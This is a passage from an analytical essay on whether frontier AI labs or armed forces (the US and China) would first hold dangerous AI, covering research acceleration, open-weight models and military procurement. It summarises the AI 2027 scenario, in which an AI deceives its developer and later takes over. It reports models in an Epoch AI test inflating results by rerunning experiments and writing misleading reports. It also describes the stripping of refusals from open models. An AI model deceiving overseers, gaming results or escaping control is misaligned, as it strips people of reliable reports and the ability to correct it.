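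Connections to weapons and command networks would also give a weaker system an advantage that could offset the labs' lead. In the second row of the table, the army reaches the danger point first if those connections make its system dangerous at less than about 65 percent of the capability a lab's system would need, which seems quite possible. With a doubling every month, that figure falls to about 18 percent, and with the 24-month gap it falls below 2 percent. These percentages have all the problems of the capability measure, but they show how quickly a fast takeoff could outweigh the army's advantage.

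A lab could reach the danger point first without being the first to lose control. The labs-first argument depends on the lab losing control soon afterwards, before the armed forces catch up. Fast progress also makes this more likely, because each month of internal use then involves a more capable system.

The formula treats *L* and *d* as independent, but they may not be. AI could speed up parts of accreditation and integration, such as checking code and writing connections to old databases. It would do less to speed up contract disputes or an official's decision to accept the risk. If a model improved every few weeks, a version might also be out of date before an army finished integrating it, and an army that insisted on testing each version thoroughly would fall further behind.

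### AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fast takeoff almost month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI systems, starting with Agent-1, and uses each to speed up work on the next. In late 2026 the Defense Department begins contracting with OpenBrain directly for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration of the company's AI.

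The decisive system is Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027. It does most of the company's research and is working against the company, which earlier agents were not, despite their faults. It makes about a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. At that speed, a gap of three and a half months would equal about fifteen years of research at the old pace, and it would hardly matter whether the Pentagon's approval process took 35 days or 420.

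OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, it carries on, and Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals rather than the company's. By December 2027, as *Beware delaying public deployment* summarises it, Agent-5 is a misaligned superintelligence, and leaders of both the company and the government defer to it.

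Large-scale military adoption comes after that. In 2028 the United States and China, each frightened of the other's build-up, use their AI systems to help them build armies of robots and new weapons. In 2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons and the robots that people have let it build.

The dangerous capability, the misalignment and the loss of control all occur first at OpenBrain. The armed forces already had contracts with the company, but not for the system that went wrong. Their later build-up still matters because it gives that system factories and machines. Without them, it might have had to wait longer or take greater risks.

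The scenario describes one possible order of events and can't be evidence for that order. It assumes that AI research speeds up enormously and that misalignment appears in the new systems during that acceleration. If research had sped up by a factor of three instead of fifty, the scenario's Pentagon would have had time to integrate something close to Agent-4, and the committee would have been arguing about a system already in military use.

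### How fast AI research is speeding up now

The best evidence on real acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. It examined benchmark results, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

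METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's version of a general capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

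The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

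Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

Anthropic had been more cautious in its public risk report in August, which said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. *Anthropic’s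 next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it meets its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

If the pace of AI progress doubled, an army that stayed the same number of months behind the labs would face a larger gap in capability. Suppose METR's early-2026 trend describes the earlier pace, and the time horizon sped up as much as Anthropic's index. The doubling time would then fall from three and a half months to less than two. An army three and a half months behind would face a model with about four times the time horizon of its own, instead of twice. With the lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup, the ratio would be about 2.6. These figures are rough because they apply a speedup in Anthropic's index to METR's time horizon,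 which is a different measure.

Counting code gives a less direct estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used standard economic models to argue that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His colleagues disagree about the modelling, and his argument depends on the new code being as good and concise as the old. Even if he is right, a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

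None of this means that AI can do the research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of that question, which Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Epoch AI asked two models to invent something comparably good to a training technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

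Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch AI accounted for its slower training and removed results that broke the rules. It also seemed to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, knowing that this would inflate the result, and wrote misleading reports. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it.

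The test covers one invention, and Owen and Bye call the results early. They also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that the models did far better than those of a year ago would have. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It argues that most tests of automated research cover narrow tasks with easily verified results. The value of a new training method is harder to check, and a model that overstates its results makes more work for the people supervising it.

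METR and Epoch AI were measuring different things, so their findings are compatible. People using AI at Anthropic are probably making progress about twice as fast as before, while AI working alone can't yet replace them. This acceleration is not the self-sustaining kind that Forethought modelled. At the end of 2026, an army with quick access to new models could still stay fairly close behind the labs. It might fall further behind if AI learned to do the rest of the research.

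### A wait before the next generation

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). To slow AI progress, one principle would require a lab that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

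Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but might be able to soon. The wait is meant to separate full self-improvement from the ordinary uses of AI in research that he accepts and labs have relied on for years, such as writing code to filter data.

For now, Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is much longer than the 24 hours it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group, though the two rules cover different uses. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights.

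Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if there were six generations between self-improving AI and a system Anthropic could no longer stop, the waits would add only 84 days. He wants the company to halt development, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

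By Häggström's arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months over six generations, several times the total gap in the Maven example. This estimate assumes that no progress happens during a wait, which is unlikely because staff could keep working with older models.

The wait would also change the order of events. A lab would have two or three months to discover that a model is misaligned before the model works on its successor, which would make a loss of control inside the lab less likely. But the rule covers only research on more capable AI. During the wait, a lab could still sell the new model, and an army could connect it to a command network.

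Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of models takes four months when the newest model helps to build the next. An army that takes three and a half months to integrate each model is almost a full generation behind. A 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to as much as six and a half months and leave the army only about half a generation behind. Slower progress would make everyone safer from a sudden takeoff, but also give armies more time to integrate a model before the labs had a much stronger one.

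An army three and a half months behind the leading lab could be running a model about as strong as the best one at a rival company. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which is why he calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial. If AI progress stays near its present speed, the army could therefore be the second or third organisation to have a dangerous model in use.

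## Open-weight models as a route into armed forces

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so an army can copy the model onto a closed network and run it there without buying it. The developer doesn't have to agree and may never find out. A foreign army can also ignore any licence term that forbids military use.

The US government has done much the same with a Chinese model, though only to test it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore could not cut off their access or see their prompts.

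The largest open models need expensive data-centre chips, but smaller ones can run on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that these smaller models match the best models' performance within a year. Even a poor army can therefore run a model close to the previous year's best.

An army that holds a model's weights can also train the model further on secret files without sharing them, and can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring users, filtering requests and banning accounts all require control over access to the model, and that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the model's training to refuse. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, report removing most refusals from a military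 version of an open OpenAI model, with little loss on other military tasks. Biddle found that the Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", but an army with an open model can reduce refusals without the developer's help.

An army that adopts an open-weight model usually doesn't get the training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the data and code needed to reproduce a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplied the information about data required by the standard definition of open source. An army can therefore test how an open model behaves but can't check what its developer trained it on, which makes a hidden fault harder to find.

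Open weights remove the part of the access lag caused by contracts and suppliers. A military that requires accreditation must still approve its own installation, and every military must still connect the model to its data and tools.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure an open model's lag as the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored as well on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

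CAISI uses a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

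Epoch AI has a general index of AI capability and a separate index for hacking, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used in October 2026. AISI also tests models' hacking ability.

| Date | What the tests cover | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | Average of the best | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
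| May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | Raschka |

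The choice of tests explains much of the spread in estimates. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models released about two months earlier, while CAISI, which included tests that aren't public, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates are probably closer to what an army would notice in use. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. This is nearly the same as comparing open models with closed ones, but only because the best open models have mostly been Chinese.

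A model can also match the leading models at one task and be far behind them at another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well below the best American models at hacking.

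The gap has both widened and narrowed since 2024. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But the 17-benchmark analysis found the gap smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, which later fell to 4 to 7 months. AISI warned that the shorter lag didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and Barry's longer estimate suggests that they took a while to do so.

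All these figures count from the closed model's public release, but labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5 about 25 weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, and Anthropic's staff had been widely using models of that class for 15 weeks before the sale date. An army that relied on American open models would therefore have been about nine months behind the lab, plus any time needed for integration. At METR's early-2026 trend, that gap is about two and a half doublings.

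### Military use outside China

Meta's usage policy for Llama forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers adapted the model anyway. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Scale AI, a contractor, immediately announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 further trained on military doctrine and the laws of war. Its intended uses included planning operations and studying an enemy's weaknesses. Meta later extended the exception to several US allies.

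Defense Llama arrived about 200 days after Llama 3. The same week, Anthropic's partners announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet for secret networks, 140 days after the model's release. The open model took longer, even though nobody had to negotiate for the weights, because a contractor still had to adapt it and host it securely.

Later projects use newer models. A US contractor has trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI published in August 2025, for military work. It runs the model on the user's own device, which would suit a ship or a patrol with no reliable connection. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Palantir was offering US agencies Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which the agencies would run and control themselves.

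Two of the eight firms cleared for classified networks in spring 2026 are closely associated with open models. Nvidia publishes Nemotron, and Reflection is a young American company that set out to build open-weight frontier models. The War Department doesn't say which models either firm will install, and it may value Nvidia more for its chips. It does say it wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. Its under secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, according to Vincent. Using several closed models would also avoid that dependence, but only an open model rules out a repeat of the dispute, because its developer has no continuing say over how the Pentagon uses it.

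Most of this evidence comes from suppliers' announcements. It shows that American forces can get open models, but it includes little about how much they use them or for what.

### Second to the capability, but not alone

Open-weight models don't yet give the Pentagon new capabilities sooner than closed models do. It had GPT-5.2 within 35 days of release and Gemini 3.1 Pro within about eight weeks. The open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo took 64 and 175 days, respectively, to match a closed model. Kimi is also Chinese, so the Pentagon would be very unlikely to put it on a classified network.

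Open weights matter far more to an army that no American lab will supply, because they shorten its wait for new AI capabilities from indefinite to several months. US allies also have some reason to want them. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos model for two weeks, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

In both cases the lab still has each new capability first, so open weights don't refute premise 4. In a fast takeoff, a model from several months ago might be harmless compared with what the lab has. In a slower one, the lab soon loses its lead, and the capability is then in many places.

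This has already begun to happen with hacking. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, completed the same attack in one of ten. It was much weaker at building exploits. It failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. By October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) had reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

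Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a 1 percent risk of losing control of its model in each of the nine months before an equivalent open model appears. Its total risk is about 9 percent. If fifty organisations then run the open model, each with a tenth of the lab's monthly risk, their combined risk is about 5 percent a month, and within two months their accumulated risk exceeds the lab's nine-month total. Most of the fifty would probably be companies, so a first loss of control would still be more likely in a civilian organisation than in an army, though it could easily happen outside any frontier lab.

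The sum treats the fifty risks as independent, but all fifty organisations would be running the same weights, with whatever faults training had left in them. If each organisation's own risk stays the same, shared faults make it less likely that at least one loses control, but more likely that several do if one does. OpenAI shut down all work involving the family of models behind its agents' break-in at Hugging Face within days, but the developer of an open model could only publish a warning. An organisation that noticed trouble could switch off its own copy, but the others would keep running, and an army using the model in secret might not report a failure or hear that others had seen the same one. AISI lists among the benefits of open models that a provider can't change or withdraw them, but after a loss of control this would prevent the provider from fixing or shutting down the copies in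 use.

The delay does give defenders time. According to AISI, people with the best closed models can use it to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. Defenders also use open models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face relied on some to fend off an attack.

### The dispute over open models

In August 2026 the Trump administration told the largest frontier labs that the government would review their new models, to make sure nobody could use them to build biological weapons or break into classified systems. The review exempts open models, including the many from China. A senior executive whose company had heard the details told the Times that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

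Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two companies have warned policymakers about powerful open models. Dario Amodei argues that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. American officials separately object to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency views Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. OpenAI has also warned against distillation, but it publishes an open model and says that Chinese progress is "not an argument against openness".

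Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, reply that more scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Closed labs stand to gain from this, since a free model a few months behind limits what they can charge. No single company can decide who uses an open model or how, which worries Amodei but which supporters see as a strength. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". In July, more than 30 companies formed an alliance to defend access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). This side has a commercial interest too, since many companies build on models they don't have to pay for. According to Mozilla, Washington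 had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

The complaint about the exemption is persuasive for American open models. Review before release is worth more for an open model because, once the weights are out, its developer can't add filters or withdraw it if testers find a dangerous ability, as the developer of a closed model can. Reviews would burden small developers, but the government could limit this by reviewing only models near the frontier, which few small firms can afford to train.

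The exemption matters less for Chinese models. Washington could forbid American companies to host or use them, but it can't make Moonshot submit a model for review or stop another country's army from downloading the weights once they are public.

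## Whether China's army is closer to its AI companies

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can run models fairly close to the frontier without an American supplier. China's government also has a long-standing policy of making civilian technology serve the army, called military-civil fusion. If the policy works as intended, the PLA might get a Chinese lab's newest model almost immediately, and premise 4, that armies get new models late, would be much weaker for China than for the United States.

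### How military-civil fusion works

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to make them more efficient. The policy has since nearly reversed. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a main part of his defence policy. Xi wants civilian firms and universities to strengthen the army and to compete with the arms makers for its contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) note in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, though its goals for the defence sector seem unchanged.

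A Communist Party commission that Xi has chaired since its creation in 2017 sets the overall policy. The Equipment Development Department, which answers to the party's Central Military Commission, oversees weapons purchases. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the "Seven Sons of National Defence", public universities that work closely with the PLA.

Several laws give the state power over companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilisation. How often officials have used such powers on AI companies isn't public. They may seldom need to, because a company that depends on the government for licences, subsidies and customers has good reason to agree to an informal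 request.

Much of the everyday work goes through tenders, in which a PLA unit publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and the unit announces the winner. Winning a public contract can lead to more profitable ones that the PLA offers only by invitation. The Decoder reports that subsidies and tax incentives also encourage civilian firms to adapt their products for military use.

Universities and joint laboratories can also link China's army to its AI companies. Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research, set up a laboratory for military-civil fusion in 2017 and has cooperation agreements with two state-owned missile and space companies. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, grew out of a Tsinghua research group. The university therefore connects a frontier AI lab to weapons makers, though this doesn't mean that Zhipu works for the army.

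### Who wins the army's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winners, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Number among the 338 | AI contracts won | Disclosed value | Average contract |
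|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declared state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | Fewer than 764 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

Firms with no declared state ownership won more contracts than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Their 764 contracts are 27 percent of all the notices. Their real share of contracts is probably higher, because CSET didn't classify firms that won only one contract. But some of these "private" firms almost certainly have undisclosed state ties.

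Established defence suppliers won the most contracts. CETC, a state-owned electronics group, won 90, and the Seven Sons won 114 between them. Among private firms, iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won the most, with 20. Most of the other private firms that McFaul and colleagues describe sell drones, simulators or data analysis, and don't train frontier models.

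The 2,090 notices that included a price total only $535.5 million over two years, about two-thirds of the combined ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 awards to four frontier labs. That total excludes classified contracts, so it can't be the PLA's whole AI budget. In 2021 CSET judged that the PLA was investing about as much in AI as the US military.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. They covered uses such as finding submarines, choosing targets and making deepfakes. Most of the relevant requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that units were trying out prototypes. The requests don't show whether anyone delivered a working system.

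### From Llama to DeepSeek

The first well-known case of the PLA adapting a large language model involved an American one. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military intelligence chatbot built on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues and reported that it was roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. Meta replied that the researchers had broken its rules, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so much on its own. The second argument has some merit, since the model was at least eleven months old and small even when new. The paper also doesn't show that any unit used ChatBIT.

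The PLA has kept using American models. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks cyber threats, judged it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defence firms had adapted models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of which describe distilling a large model into a smaller one. In one paper, a military intelligence unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. The paper appeared in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was more than two years old.

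Chinese models have since become good enough for the PLA to ask for them by name. In October 2024 it sought Zhipu's GLM for an office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which describes a report by two US House committees. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and in March a PLA unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and be capable of "intelligent attack" (McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*). Later requests included translation, flight path analysis and a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles.

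In January 2026 the PLA wanted servers for a command system that would support both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Another project required four families of models, including Moonshot's Kimi, to write software and build agents on a network with no internet connection. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that within six months, dozens of procurement notices had called for DeepSeek, and that private companies had won most of the contracts. The military's procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny fraction of the total. One of the biggest contracts went to a private firm in Shanxi whose machines mostly use Huawei's chips.

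None of this required DeepSeek to cooperate, because its weights are public. The PLA's quick access to Chinese models therefore comes at least as much from open weights as from military-civil fusion.

### How long the PLA waits

Nobody has published a measurement of how long after a model's release the PLA gets access to it. The Anhui procurement notice came about two months after DeepSeek released R1, but it was only a request for a cyber range. The unit might already have been running R1, or it might never have received the range. If the supplier delivered within three to six months of the notice, as in many of the requests CSET studied, a working prototype would have existed five to eight months after R1's release.

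People who expect military-civil fusion to give the PLA near-immediate access can point out that a Chinese lab could not publicly refuse the army the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. McFaul and Bresnick have little doubt that the PLA is moving quickly. The House committees go further and suggest that Zhipu has a direct channel to the PLA. They report that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026.

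The committees have only "moderate confidence" in the channel and don't report what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have been buying software. If they were getting models before release, that would matter a great deal, because open weights can't provide early access. But the best public evidence of an intelligence agency using a model unavailable to ordinary customers comes from the United States, where the National Security Agency has experimented with Anthropic's Mythos.

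Sceptics argue that owning a model is easier than putting it to use. Secrecy slows its use, as it does in the United States. The military researchers who used GPT-3.5 considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified material, and suppliers need special approval to work on secret projects. The PLA has also traditionally bought major weapons only from state-owned companies. Private firms still face high barriers, though one, Sichuan Tengden, has sold the PLA a complete combat drone.

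Poor data is another obstacle. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defence experts worried about whether the PLA could collect enough useful military data, protect its networks and test AI properly. Bresnick also co-wrote the CSET studies that describe the PLA's rapid experiments. The findings are compatible because an army can try many models quickly and still be bad at using them in a war.

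Cheung and Lau cite PLA experts who found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. The more compact V3 model sometimes recommended unstable or high-risk tactics, including choosing targets too aggressively. In late 2025, Cheung and Lau wrote that the PLA was still at an early stage of adopting DeepSeek.

Corruption purges have reached the officials who buy the PLA's equipment. Li Shangfu ran the Equipment Development Department for five years before becoming defence minister in 2023. He lost that job within months, and in 2024 the party expelled him for bribery. Officials who have seen colleagues purged may be slow to sign contracts with unfamiliar firms. But the purges didn't stop the AI contracts in CSET's records. The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

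Chips are scarce too. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to use with two modest models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, although American export rules bar Chinese buyers from getting these chips. Other requests were for Chinese hardware. According to Cheung, the PLA is moving towards Huawei's chips, though the Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders he had seen. The shortage probably hinders Chinese AI labs, which need huge numbers of chips for training, more than a PLA unit that only wants to run a finished model.

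The sceptics are right about integration, but their case on access is weak, at least for open models, because a unit with chips and a few engineers could start testing a new one within days.

### Compared with the United States

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Access lag | 35 days to about 8 weeks in some recent cases, 4 days in one official's account | No figure; could be days for an open model |
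| Access before public release | The NSA may have had Mythos early | Nothing confirmed |
| Users | 1.7 million on GenAI.mil by September 2026 | No figure |
| Depth of integration | Frontier models in Maven, used in the war with Iran | Office work, research and prototypes; no confirmed use in battle |
| Integration lag | At most about 16 months for Claude; less than five months to replace it | No figure; contracts often allow three to six months |
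| Legal power over firms | Can put defence orders first and ban a supplier, but companies can fight it in court | Broad duties to assist, with little prospect of a court stopping the state |

The United States has the better-documented record on integration because its forces, unlike China's, have fought a war with these systems. China has more legal power over its companies, which would matter most for a model that a Chinese lab had not published. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it did, military-civil fusion could give the PLA models that other armies couldn't simply download.

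### Two delays to add up

For the PLA to be the first to hold a dangerous capability, it would have to be ahead of the world's leading lab, which is at present American. Two delays stand in the way. The frontier gap is the time Chinese labs take to match the leading lab, and the army gap is the time the PLA then takes to integrate the Chinese model:

**PLA's delay behind the leading lab = frontier gap + army gap**

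Most estimates put Chinese models three to eight months behind the frontier. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited Epoch AI's finding that they had been seven months behind on average since 2023. American experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer put the gap at perhaps six months or less. The Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese labs had gained ground during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025).

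The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China say that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. They rely on an American developer's September 2026 report that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier, which implies a gap only slightly shorter than six months. The gap was more than six months if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model widely. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. This was the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

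Suppose Chinese models trail the leading lab's by six months (the frontier gap) and the PLA integrates each one the day it comes out (an army gap of zero). The PLA would then be six months behind the leading lab's release, or seven and a half months behind the lab's own staff if they used the model for six weeks before release. In the earlier example of a fast switch in Maven, American forces were three and a half months behind the lab's staff. So even same-day integration would leave the PLA well behind the lab, and probably behind the Pentagon. At METR's early-2026 trend, the length of tasks models can handle doubles about twice in seven and a half months, so the lab's model could handle tasks roughly four times as long as the PLA's could.

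If Zhipu gave the PLA each model two months before release, the PLA's delay behind the leading lab's staff would fall from seven and a half months to five and a half. To eliminate the delay, the PLA would need each model seven and a half months before release, when Zhipu might not have finished training it. The weakness in this argument is that outsiders measure the frontier gap from published models. If a Chinese lab kept a much stronger model to itself, as Anthropic does with Model 2, it would be closer to the frontier than anyone abroad could tell.

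Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a poor way to close the frontier gap completely. The House committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 this way, and China's government rejects the accusations. Even if they are true, a lab can't distil a model that its developer keeps in-house, because the lab has no way to query it.

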